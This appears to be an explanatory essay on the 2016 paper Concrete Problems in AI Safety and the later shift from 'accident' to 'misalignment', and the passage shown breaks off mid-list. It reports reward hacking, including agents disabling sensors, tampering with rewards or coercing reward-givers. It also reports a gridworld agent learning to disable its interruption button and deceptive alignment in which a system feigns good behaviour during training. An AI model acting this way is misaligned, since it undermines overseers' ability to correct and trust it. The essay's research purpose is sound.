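# Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016) and the framing of AI risk as accidents

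## What did the 2016 paper call an accident, and why?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), is a research paper about machine learning systems that do harm nobody intended. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from data or practice instead of following rules written by a person. The paper calls such unintended harm an accident. It divides the subject into five research problems and illustrates them all with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

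Six people wrote the paper. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a Google research group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a new laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth* describes his research question as how people can measure whether a machine does what they want once it understands the world better than they do. Schulman and Steinhardt later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research roadmap with "Alignment" as one of its four headings.

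The paper came out as a preprint in June 2016, and OpenAI and Google both announced it on their websites. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), dated 21 June, OpenAI credited Google Brain with leading the work and explained that preventing accidents means "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do". Olah (2016) announced it for Google a day later in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he complained that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He described the five problems as "minor issues today" that were worth studying for the sake of future systems.

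### The definition

The definition depends on the idea of an objective function, the formal measure that engineers build or train a system to maximise. Amodei's examples in a podcast interview included the share of words a speech recogniser gets right and the chance of winning for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*).

Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Training adjusts the system towards actions that bring higher rewards, so the reward serves as the objective function. Engineers use this method for robots and game-playing programs. A particular hazard of the method is that the system can break things while it learns, because it learns by acting.

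In their introduction Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems" under any of three conditions. The designers specify the wrong objective function, or they are careless about the learning process, or they make some other implementation error connected with machine learning. (The abstract has a shorter version, which blames "poor design".)

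The definition is broad. It covers any harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from a fault in how people built the system, regardless of the size of the harm or the intelligence of the system. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also notes that the public often refers to work on accident risk as "AI safety", so the definition was not meant to cover only a small part of the subject.

### Three causes and five problems

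The authors sort accidents by the point in the design process at which things went wrong.

Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective function, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do the harmful thing. Two of the five problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, arise this way. A negative side effect is damage to something the objective function leaves out, as when the cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its cameras so that it finds none, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

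In other cases the designer knows the right objective, or could at least recognise success, but can't check very often. Suppose the real aim is an office that its user would be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training example, so engineers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the resulting problem scalable oversight. Its example robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, without asking the staff about every object it picks up. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei added the harder case of a concert ticket, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow.

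The remaining accidents happen even though the objective is correct, because the system learned from too little or badly chosen data, or because its model is too simple for the job. Safe exploration is the problem of trying things out without causing disaster. The robot needs to experiment with mopping strategies, for example, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system learned in and those it meets in use. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap.

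On distributional shift, Concrete Problems in AI Safety is most concerned with errors made with high confidence. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and some of the paper's six authors had seen such systems report great certainty in their wrong transcriptions, which leaves users with no warning. Likewise, if a medical classifier is sure of a wrong diagnosis, no doctor will think to look at the file.

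The three causes overlap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that using easily evaluated substitutes for the real objective makes side effects and reward hacking worse, since a thorough inspection might have caught both.

### An agenda, with no results of its own

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a research agenda, as Krakovna (2016) called it in her title, *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. Amodei likewise called it "more kind of an agenda paper" and said that he and his colleagues meant to follow it with work on real systems. The paper reviews earlier research, lists many possible remedies and suggests experiments, but it reports no experiments of its own. The authors admit that its coverage is uneven, because exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, while many of their ideas about wrong objectives were preliminary.

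The paper's treatment of side effects illustrates its method. A designer could subtract from the robot's reward a penalty for changing its surroundings, such as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stayed passive. The designer then has to define "passive". Standing still is not always a suitable definition, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause the kind of damage the penalty is meant to prevent. There are other difficulties, such as deciding whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

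The authors leave these questions open and propose a test. Put a simulated agent in a toy world where it has to move a block past a lot of vases, change the layout every time, and see whether the penalty teaches it to avoid vases that no one told it about. They suggest something comparable for each of the other problems:

- For reward hacking, simulated worlds with a "delusion box", a device through which an agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to receive high reward.
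- For scalable oversight, a simple balancing task in which the agent sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts. Does it still learn almost as fast?
- For safe exploration, a set of toy worlds with many different traps, each of which a careful agent could foresee.
- For distributional shift, a speech recogniser that learns from a standard dataset and then gives honest estimates of its own reliability on noisy or accented speech.

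A graduate student could have started on any of these in 2016.

### The choice of word

The authors never argue for the word "accident" as such. They argue for a way of discussing the danger, and the word fits it.

Much of the public worry about AI at the time came from Nick Bostrom's bestselling *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far outperform people. Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the focus on superintelligence had been poorly received in the AI community, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who thought it distracted from real problems with existing AI. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

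Amodei and colleagues wanted to discuss safety without having this quarrel. They write that public discussion of accidents has focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective function, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They add that invoking them can lead to needless and imprecise speculation, citing two of Bostrom's critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, on this point. They think it more productive to start from practical issues with current techniques.

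*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts a superintelligent agent with a bad objective as an extreme case of an accident, although it leaves that scenario out of its examples.

Amodei said in the interview that he had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and found them thought-provoking. He supposed that reward hacking or side effects in a system more powerful than humans would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. His disagreement with people who worked directly on those scenarios was "more tactical". He wanted problems on which a researcher could try a fix, see what remained of the problem and try again. In 2016, the authors could only guess whether lessons from toy worlds and cleaning robots would carry over to much stronger systems, and they said so. They expected the same basic difficulties to become more important as AI improved,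 but had no results yet to support this.

The approach seems to have worked as diplomacy. Amodei said that the response had been "extremely positive", including from people who had no patience with long-term worries. He was describing the reception of his own paper two months after it appeared, so his account warrants some caution. But Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". On the other side of the debate, Krakovna, who had commented on a draft, praised the paper as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

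Concrete Problems in AI Safety also uses the word "accident" to separate its subject from privacy, fairness, security and the economic effects of AI, though it supports work on all of them. Near the end it sets apart abuse, or harm that a person deliberately brings about with an AI system, which later writers mostly call misuse. Security problems and abuse both differ from accidents because someone intends harm. A footnote explains how they differ from each other. A criminal who fools a face recognition system attacks somebody else's legitimate system, which is a security problem. A criminal who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website commits abuse.

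Intent does not clearly separate accidents from unfairness, since a system can discriminate without anyone having planned it. Amodei gave the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He blamed training data that lacked people with darker skin and described the episode as a case of distributional shift, which would make it an accident, but it is plainly a fairness problem too. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that many of the neighbouring topics overlap with accidents.

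With machine learning about to enter industrial control and health care, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls small-scale accidents "a very concrete threat", partly because they could justifiably reduce public trust in automated systems. It calls the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge", but considers it prudent to prepare for them because reinforcement learning is spreading, agents and their environments are becoming more complex, and systems are becoming more autonomous. Autonomy matters because a system that runs a power grid can do damage before anyone can correct it, whereas a speech recogniser's mistake produces a bad transcript.

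### Earlier uses

The expression predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came close to it in 1984. Minsky (1984), in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, warned that people who let their servants, including programs, choose how to achieve their goals risk "accidents and incidents" in which they learn too late that the servants misread those goals. He also wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead programs that make themselves more powerful to put their goals ahead of ours. His warning includes the faulty design in the 2016 definition and shares most of its spirit, but he allowed that the misreading might be malicious, a possibility the 2016 paper does not raise.

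The phrase "AI accident" appears in a 2012 University of Cambridge article about a proposed research centre for extinction-level risks. In it, the philosopher Huw Price recalled that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought in his gloomier moods that cancer and heart disease were less likely to kill him than an "AI accident" was. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) placed the remark in a taxi in the summer of 2011 and described the two risks as equal, so the exact words are uncertain. Tallinn evidently meant a catastrophe, but neither he nor Minsky defined the term.

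The paper names two nearer sources of inspiration, both informal. One is Christiano's series of online essays, *AI Control*, on which the discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily. The other is Steinhardt's June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Steinhardt asks whether AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and whether it needs further precautions. He answers yes to the first question and, more tentatively, yes to the second.

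His "ordinary engineering" category covers fragile systems, such as a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a dataset that looked much the same. His "extraordinary engineering" category covers, among other dangers, what he calls mis-optimization, in which a highly capable AI gains great power, pursues too narrow a goal and harms people in the process. A year later, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he wrote with five co-authors, called both kinds of failure accidents.

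## Which kinds of failure did that definition put together?

Amodei and colleagues define an accident in their abstract, introduction and second section, and the three definitions don't cover exactly the same failures.

In the abstract, accidents result from "poor design of real-world AI systems". This requires a bad engineering decision, but not necessarily one about machine learning. The introduction's three conditions all require a fault related to machine learning. If a cleaning robot hurts someone because a badly designed wheel came off, the harm fits the abstract's wording but not the introduction's. The second section doesn't require fault at all. It defines an accident, "very broadly", as a situation in which a designer had some task in mind and the system for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results". Because the results must be unexpected, this definition excludes a harm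 that the designer foresaw and disregarded, even though that harm was also unintended.

The difference matters most when careful people train a system on a correct objective and it goes wrong anyway. The broad wording covers this case, but the abstract's wording covers it only if one calls the design poor in hindsight.

### When the objective is wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" divides this large group by whether the harm would happen "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If it would, the objective function is at fault.

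Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes five steps and breaks a vase, so it scores 5. The route around the vase takes seven steps and scores 3. A robot that maximises its score breaks the vase, and more practice only makes it take the direct route more reliably. The designer can change the outcome by adding a penalty for breaking the vase, but the penalty has to exceed the 2 points lost on the extra steps.

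Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built almost exactly this situation in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Gridworlds are tiny simulated worlds laid out like a chessboard, and in this one a box blocks the way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. The quick route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. It scores 45, while a longer route that leaves the box movable scores 43, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a later paper that reuses the test. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the program, which deducts 10 points for a cornered box. On that score the quick route gets 35 and the longer one still gets 43. Neither of the learning programs that Leike and colleagues tested took into account whether it could move the box back.

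A penalty for breaking vases works only if somebody thought of vases. A more general penalty, for any change from the room's initial state, also gives the robot a reason to undo changes made by other people. Suppose the robot loses a point for every object that is out of its original place. If someone then leaves a mug on the desk, the robot can regain a point by taking it away. Comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had stayed passive removes this incentive, because the mug would be on the desk in either case.

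But the passive comparison also has a problem, as Leike and colleagues point out. The box would have stayed put if the robot had done nothing, so moving it counts as an impact. A robot might collect its reward for delivering the box and then carry it back to cancel that impact. They suggest measuring how hard it would be to return to an earlier, acceptable state, which is roughly what their hidden score measures for the cornered box.

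Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. They found that it measures how precise the robot's control is rather than how large its effects are. Being able to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the button is either pressed or not. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

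A different example illustrates reward hacking. A robot earns 1 point for each of ten steps in which it sees no mess. If it spends four steps cleaning, it scores 6. If it shuts its eyes at the start, it scores 10. Better cleaning can't close this gap, because even a robot that cleaned the whole office in one step would score only 9.

Amodei and colleagues list six sources of such loopholes:

- The system can't fully observe its goal. The robot's camera gives an imperfect view of the office, so the designer pays for what the camera shows.
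- Complicated systems have more bugs, and a more capable agent has more ways of finding one that affects its reward.
- Some rewards depend on abstract concepts that a neural network has to learn from examples, and unusual inputs can fool the network.
- A measure can stop tracking success once a system pushes hard on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A robot's use of bleach may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, until the designer pays for bleach and the robot pours it down the drain.
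- Feedback can swamp the original purpose. If an advertising program shows popular advertisements in larger type, a brief burst of clicks can turn into permanent dominance.
- Something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent that can act on the world may be able to tamper with it. Where a person gives the reward, the agent has a reason to coerce that person.

### When the objective is right

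Leike and colleagues also built a world with a lake of lava and a bridge across it. Two programs practised there for a million steps, and then the researchers moved the bridge up or down by one cell. The programs' average scores in the new layout were −72.5 and −78.5. In some runs the program went straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The reward was what the designers wanted. The failure was a clear case of distributional shift, because the programs had learned a route that no longer existed.

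Now suppose a robot earns 10 points for each mess it removes, in an office where every mess happens to lie beside a green bin. Going to the mess and going to the green bin earn the same score there, so the reward doesn't favour either. If the robot learns to go to the bin, then in a new office with the messes by the door, it will steer neatly around chairs and people, arrive at the green bin and scrub a clean floor. It still does everything well except choose where to go, so it isn't confused in the way the lava programs were.

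The four failures respond to different remedies.

| Failure | Better learning | Better objective | Different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | No, the shortcut becomes more reliable | Yes, with a charge above 2 points | No, if the reward stays the same |
| Shuts its eyes | No | Yes, if the designer can find a measure that the robot can't spoil | No, if the reward stays the same |
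| Falls into the lava | Often | The reward is already right | Yes, with bridges in many places |
| Goes to the green bin | Not by itself | The reward is already right | Yes, with messes in many places |

The green bin also shows that the 2016 dividing line is ambiguous about where the infinite data comes from. Even infinite data from the old office would not distinguish the two goals, but infinite data from every kind of office would. Amodei and colleagues presumably meant the latter, in which case the robot counts as having the right objective.

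### Competence and general causes

Amodei and colleagues argue that general causes, such as goals a system can only partly observe, make the right objective hard for anyone to choose, even a good engineer. This is their answer to the view that bad objective functions "reflect failures in competence by individual designers".

The designer of the robot that shuts its eyes wants to reward it for a clean office, but no sensor measures whether the office is clean. Rewarding the robot for each mess it removes gives it a reason to make messes, and rewarding it for a satisfied user gives it a reason to hide the dirt. A skilled designer will get further than an unskilled one before running into trouble, but both face the same problem.

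The argument is weaker for some of the other sources of reward hacking. A bug in the code that computes the reward is an ordinary mistake, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recommends careful engineering against it. The paper also concedes that designers of simple systems can often correct such problems without much harm, as when a company tests an advertising program and replaces it after losing some revenue. Its evidence is a collection of cases from different fields. In one, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Such cases show that reward hacking occurs in many settings, but not what proportion of wrong objectives a competent designer would have avoided.

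The argument seems right about limited sensors and about rewards that a system can reach and alter, because care alone can't remove either problem. But it is hard to reconcile with the abstract's phrase "poor design", which is an unfair name for much of what the paper describes if competent people can't reliably write down the right objective.

### Later divisions

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, made the 2016 distinction measurable. Each of their gridworlds has a visible reward, *R*, and a hidden performance score, *R*\*, which records what the designers really want. They call a difficulty a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. Side effects and reward hacking are therefore specification problems, while safe exploration and distributional shift are robustness problems. They left out scalable oversight because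 they found it hard to express as a gridworld.

They had a practical reason for the split. A more robust program earns more reward, so ordinary training already encourages robustness, but it does nothing to correct a faulty reward. They concluded that specification problems should probably have priority in safety research. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) have since rerun the gridworlds with language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. Training small models further on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score. Larger models nearly solved two of the robustness tasks but still did badly when the lava moved.

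Christiano, one of the 2016 paper's six authors, classified failures differently. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", even if it fails. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned, because the assistant was trying to please them. An aligned assistant may also fail to notice that an action has a bad side effect.

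Side effects therefore fall on both sides of Christiano's line. One robot breaks the vase because it doesn't know that its owner cares about vases, and would have gone around it if it had known. Another knows this but breaks the vase anyway to gain 2 points. Both events are accidents under the 2016 definition, and they would look the same in a gridworld that records only positions and scores.

Christiano preferred the narrow definition because he thought the other problems were much less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He also admitted that it was "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what it means for a machine to try. He thought it a mistake to assume that a system tries to do whatever its training rewarded, and gave the example of human beings, whom evolution optimised for reproduction but who often want other things.

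*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for one kind of system. It defines an optimizer as a program that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Training is a search of this sort, and it may produce a network that also searches, called a mesa-optimizer. In that case there are two objectives: the base objective, which the engineers use in training, and the mesa-objective, which the trained network uses to choose its actions. Outer alignment means making the base objective match the designers' intentions, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

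Hubinger and colleagues give the example of another cleaning robot, whose learned objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well and scores well. Later it vacuums up the soil from a potted plant. Its designers never asked for a full dust bag, so the failure did not come from specifying the wrong objective. The paper was theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

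### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the effect in trained systems in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), without assuming anything about an internal search. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The program sees only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

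The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. To find out what goal it had learned, they made the end wall permeable. If it had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it got that far. Moving right had earned the full reward throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin.

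Variety in the training levels helped only when it included the coin's position. Training on 100,000 levels with different obstacles did not prevent the failure, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence. The test considers the path τ that a program follows in the new environment. It compares *p*_agt(τ), the probability that something pursuing one of a range of goals would follow that path, with *p*_dev(τ), the probability that a simple machine would follow it by reacting to its surroundings with fixed rules and some randomness. If the reward is low and *p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ), the program has pursued the wrong goal. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path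 to the wrong place came from a goal-seeker, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds.

Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2022) uses the word "accidents" much more narrowly than Concrete Problems in AI Safety did. In the 2022 paper's account, the only risks from a loss of capability are "accidents due to incompetence", while a system that keeps its abilities but has the wrong goal can steer into situations as bad as its abilities allow.

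*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how much worse that can be. A program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always went the wrong way, the program followed that partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe its score falling. It scored far below a program that moved at random.

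Shah and colleagues also repeated the coin experiment. Letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough to teach the program to find coins wherever they were. They warn against relying on this fix, because designers must guess in advance which features of the world will change. Better learning may do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* describes a system that plans with an internal model of the world and judges the results by a biased standard. A better model would make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

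Changing how much weight training gives to different situations may help, even if the reward for each situation stays the same. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so rare levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour have little effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* reports a proof that approximately maximising the average can leave the wrong goal in place, while minimising the worst shortfall from the best possible score cannot. In experiments, methods based on that shortfall were more robust but did not always reach the theoretical ideal.

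### Failures without a category

The green-bin robot nominally fits the 2016 scheme, since Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as part of the wider problem of robustness and cite the 2016 discussion of distributional shift. But that discussion is about systems that misjudge their situation. Its example of a dangerous agent is one that overloads a power grid because it wrongly and confidently believes that a region is short of electricity. This agent has a sensible aim and bad information, and many of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues discuss are ways for a system to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation. The green-bin robot may have all its facts right and still pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* also points out that a system can learn the wrong goal from a reward that was already wrong, so the two failures can occur together.

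"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions resistance to being switched off only briefly, in its discussion of side effects. Leike and colleagues later built a gridworld to test for it, in which a program can take a detour to press a button that stops it from being interrupted. One of the two programs they tested learned to press the button.

The clearest gap is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A system might acquire a goal other than the intended one, understand that it is in training, and behave well so that it can pursue that goal later. Even if the reward were correct and the training data varied, the system's good behaviour would not be evidence of its goal. Amodei and colleagues come nearest to this when they discuss trip wires, loopholes that a designer plants to catch a system hacking its reward. They warn that a sufficiently capable agent could recognise and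 avoid a trip wire while still doing harm in less obvious ways.

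## How did "misalignment" come to replace "accident"?

"Alignment" was already in use when Amodei and colleagues defined accidents in 2016. Over the next decade, "misalignment" replaced "accident" for only some of the cases they had described, those in which a capable system pursues something its developers don't want. The change happened mostly among people who worry about very capable systems. Some writers kept "accident" for the other cases, while others called them "mistakes" or "reliability" problems.

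### Two vocabularies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described something close to what Amodei and colleagues called a negative side effect on 14 November 2014, 19 months before their paper. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. The condition of the vase in the robot's path is one such variable.

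Russell's remedy was to change the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", as he put it on the website Edge. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by the Cambridge research centre CSER, adds his comparison with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is part of the research. By April 2015 the phrase had spread enough that Quanta Magazine's interviewer asked him what it meant in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*.

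The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, adopted the word at about the same time. It had been calling its subject "Friendly AI" and wanted a new name. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in an online discussion, *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?*, that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014. Russell spoke of "value alignment", but MIRI dropped "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. Another participant in the discussion identifies a 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, as MIRI's first paper to use the term.

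That agenda called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The 2016 definition of an accident, by contrast, applies to systems at any level of capability.

Christiano used both terms. In 2016, while helping to write about accidents, he preferred a third, "AI control", for making sure that systems don't "competently pursue the wrong thing", according to a chronology in *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*. He renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* within the next two years, and published his definition of an aligned system in 2018. According to the same chronology, the word "alignment" became popular that year, when the researcher Rohin Shah published the first issue of a newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July. In 2020, *AI safety*, a statistical survey of the literature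 by Juric, Sandic and Brcic, named value alignment as the field's most important long-term research topic.

Much of this history comes from participants' recollections, so the exact order of adoption is uncertain. But it shows that nobody coined "alignment" to correct the 2016 paper.

### The 2017 case for "accidents"

At least one person wanted the safety community to use "accident" more. In 2017 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, proposed saying "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The contributor complained that "AI risk" could mean any danger from AI, yet many organisations used it specifically for a catastrophe caused by a system that nobody had meant to be harmful.

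The contributor used the 2016 definition and stressed that it set no upper limit on the size of an accident. It covers both a robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner and a superintelligence that converts the world into paperclips.

There were several reasons for the proposal. Sceptics about superintelligence still care about smaller failures, so if everyone spoke of accidents, they would disagree with non-sceptics only about how severe an accident to worry about. Newcomers would understand at once that no malice was involved, and could start from familiar events such as the 2010 "flash crash" on the stock market. Officials who feared ridicule for mentioning extinction could discuss accidents of every size, which would include the largest unless somebody excluded them. Engineers already try to prevent car accidents and bridge collapses, and would find "car risk" oddly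 vague.

One commenter objected that AI researchers already worry about accidents in the narrow sense, such as self-driving car crashes, and might endorse "preventing AI accidents" with only those in mind. People who wanted support for Bostrom's and MIRI's long-term concerns could then claim that the researchers agreed with them. The commenter wrote that they would get fewer funny looks, but only because the issues had been muddled. Another reader pointed out that "accident" doesn't convey the scale of the disaster.

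The first commenter's argument seems stronger. If two people agree about car crashes but disagree about superintelligence, using one word for both doesn't resolve the disagreement and makes it harder to see. Still, the word's breadth had helped Amodei and colleagues get a hearing from people who disliked talk of superintelligence, so the proposal wasn't foolish. That breadth may have mattered more in 2017, when the subject still had to be introduced to people, than it would later.

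### Accident, misuse and structure

"Accident" was more successful in policy writing, where it was paired with "misuse." In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* described dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse as "a prevailing approach in the field." Misuse covered unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones, while accidents covered unintended behavior by the system. The typical example of an accident was a self-driving car that misunderstood its surroundings.

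Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, thought that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse left out a great deal. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and on one person who should have acted differently, either a careless engineer or a malicious user. But sometimes changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They cite the view that European railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Similarly, AI that made nuclear submarines easier to track could push a frightened government to strike first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

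They called this the structural perspective, and applied it to apparent accidents too. When an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives.

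Policy writers were also using "accident" more narrowly. In *AI Accidents*, a brief for a Washington think tank, Arnold and Toner (2021) attribute accidents to the fragility of machine learning and warn that even the most advanced tools "can unpredictably fail". That fits the lava programs of the previous section well enough, but it is a less natural description of a program that avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong goal.

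### Objections to the word

David Krueger, an AI researcher, attacked the distinction more directly in a 2023 post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). He argued that "accident" suggests an event nobody could have foreseen, when the likely cause of an AI catastrophe is a plain danger that developers didn't take seriously enough, so calling it an accident excuses them. He found "misuse" misleading too, because it suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. Krueger expected something in between, where fairly selfish people accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

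Several readers didn't think "accident" implied that nobody was at fault. One replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of a shop. Rohin Shah noted that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that implied nobody in particular was at fault.

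The replies' reading of "accident" fits ordinary English better, but Krueger's has some support in the 2016 paper, whose second section counts only unexpected results as accidents.

 

In another reply, a reader argued that writers need a name for cases where a powerful AI kills everyone and the people who switched it on didn't want that. Newcomers often assume that a warning about AI must be about people who do want it, because the alternative sounds like science fiction. Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would probably be a better word than "accident". He also allowed that the distinction between accident and misuse had likely been a useful simplification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and said he mainly objected to treating them as the only two possibilities. The reader agreed, and gave the example of two countries that each tell their AI to win a war. The AIs could wipe out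 humanity between them even if both did as they were told.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, objects both to AI researchers who define safety as preventing "failures due to accidents" and to those who define it as alignment with human values. In her field, safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and a system can do harm while working exactly as intended.

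She illustrates this with two rules for a self-driving car. The first is a system requirement, which states what the car is for: it must move into the correct lane before a turn. The second is a safety requirement: the car must not cross into a lane if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could obey the first rule and still force a cyclist off the road. Khlaaf puts alignment with the first kind of rule because it concerns whether a system meets somebody's intent. She argues that developers who treat alignment as safety can avoid asking what harm the intent itself might do.

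The car that forces out the cyclist resembles what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls a negative side effect, and its objective could be called wrong because it left out the cyclist. But that explanation works only if the designer would regret the harm. If the designer knows about the harm and accepts it, neither "accident" nor "misaligned with its developer" fits, but Khlaaf's definition of safety still applies.

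### Google DeepMind's four areas

Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe both later signed a long paper from Google DeepMind that drops "accident" as a category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, they mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They name four areas of risk:

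- Misuse, in which a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment, in which the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
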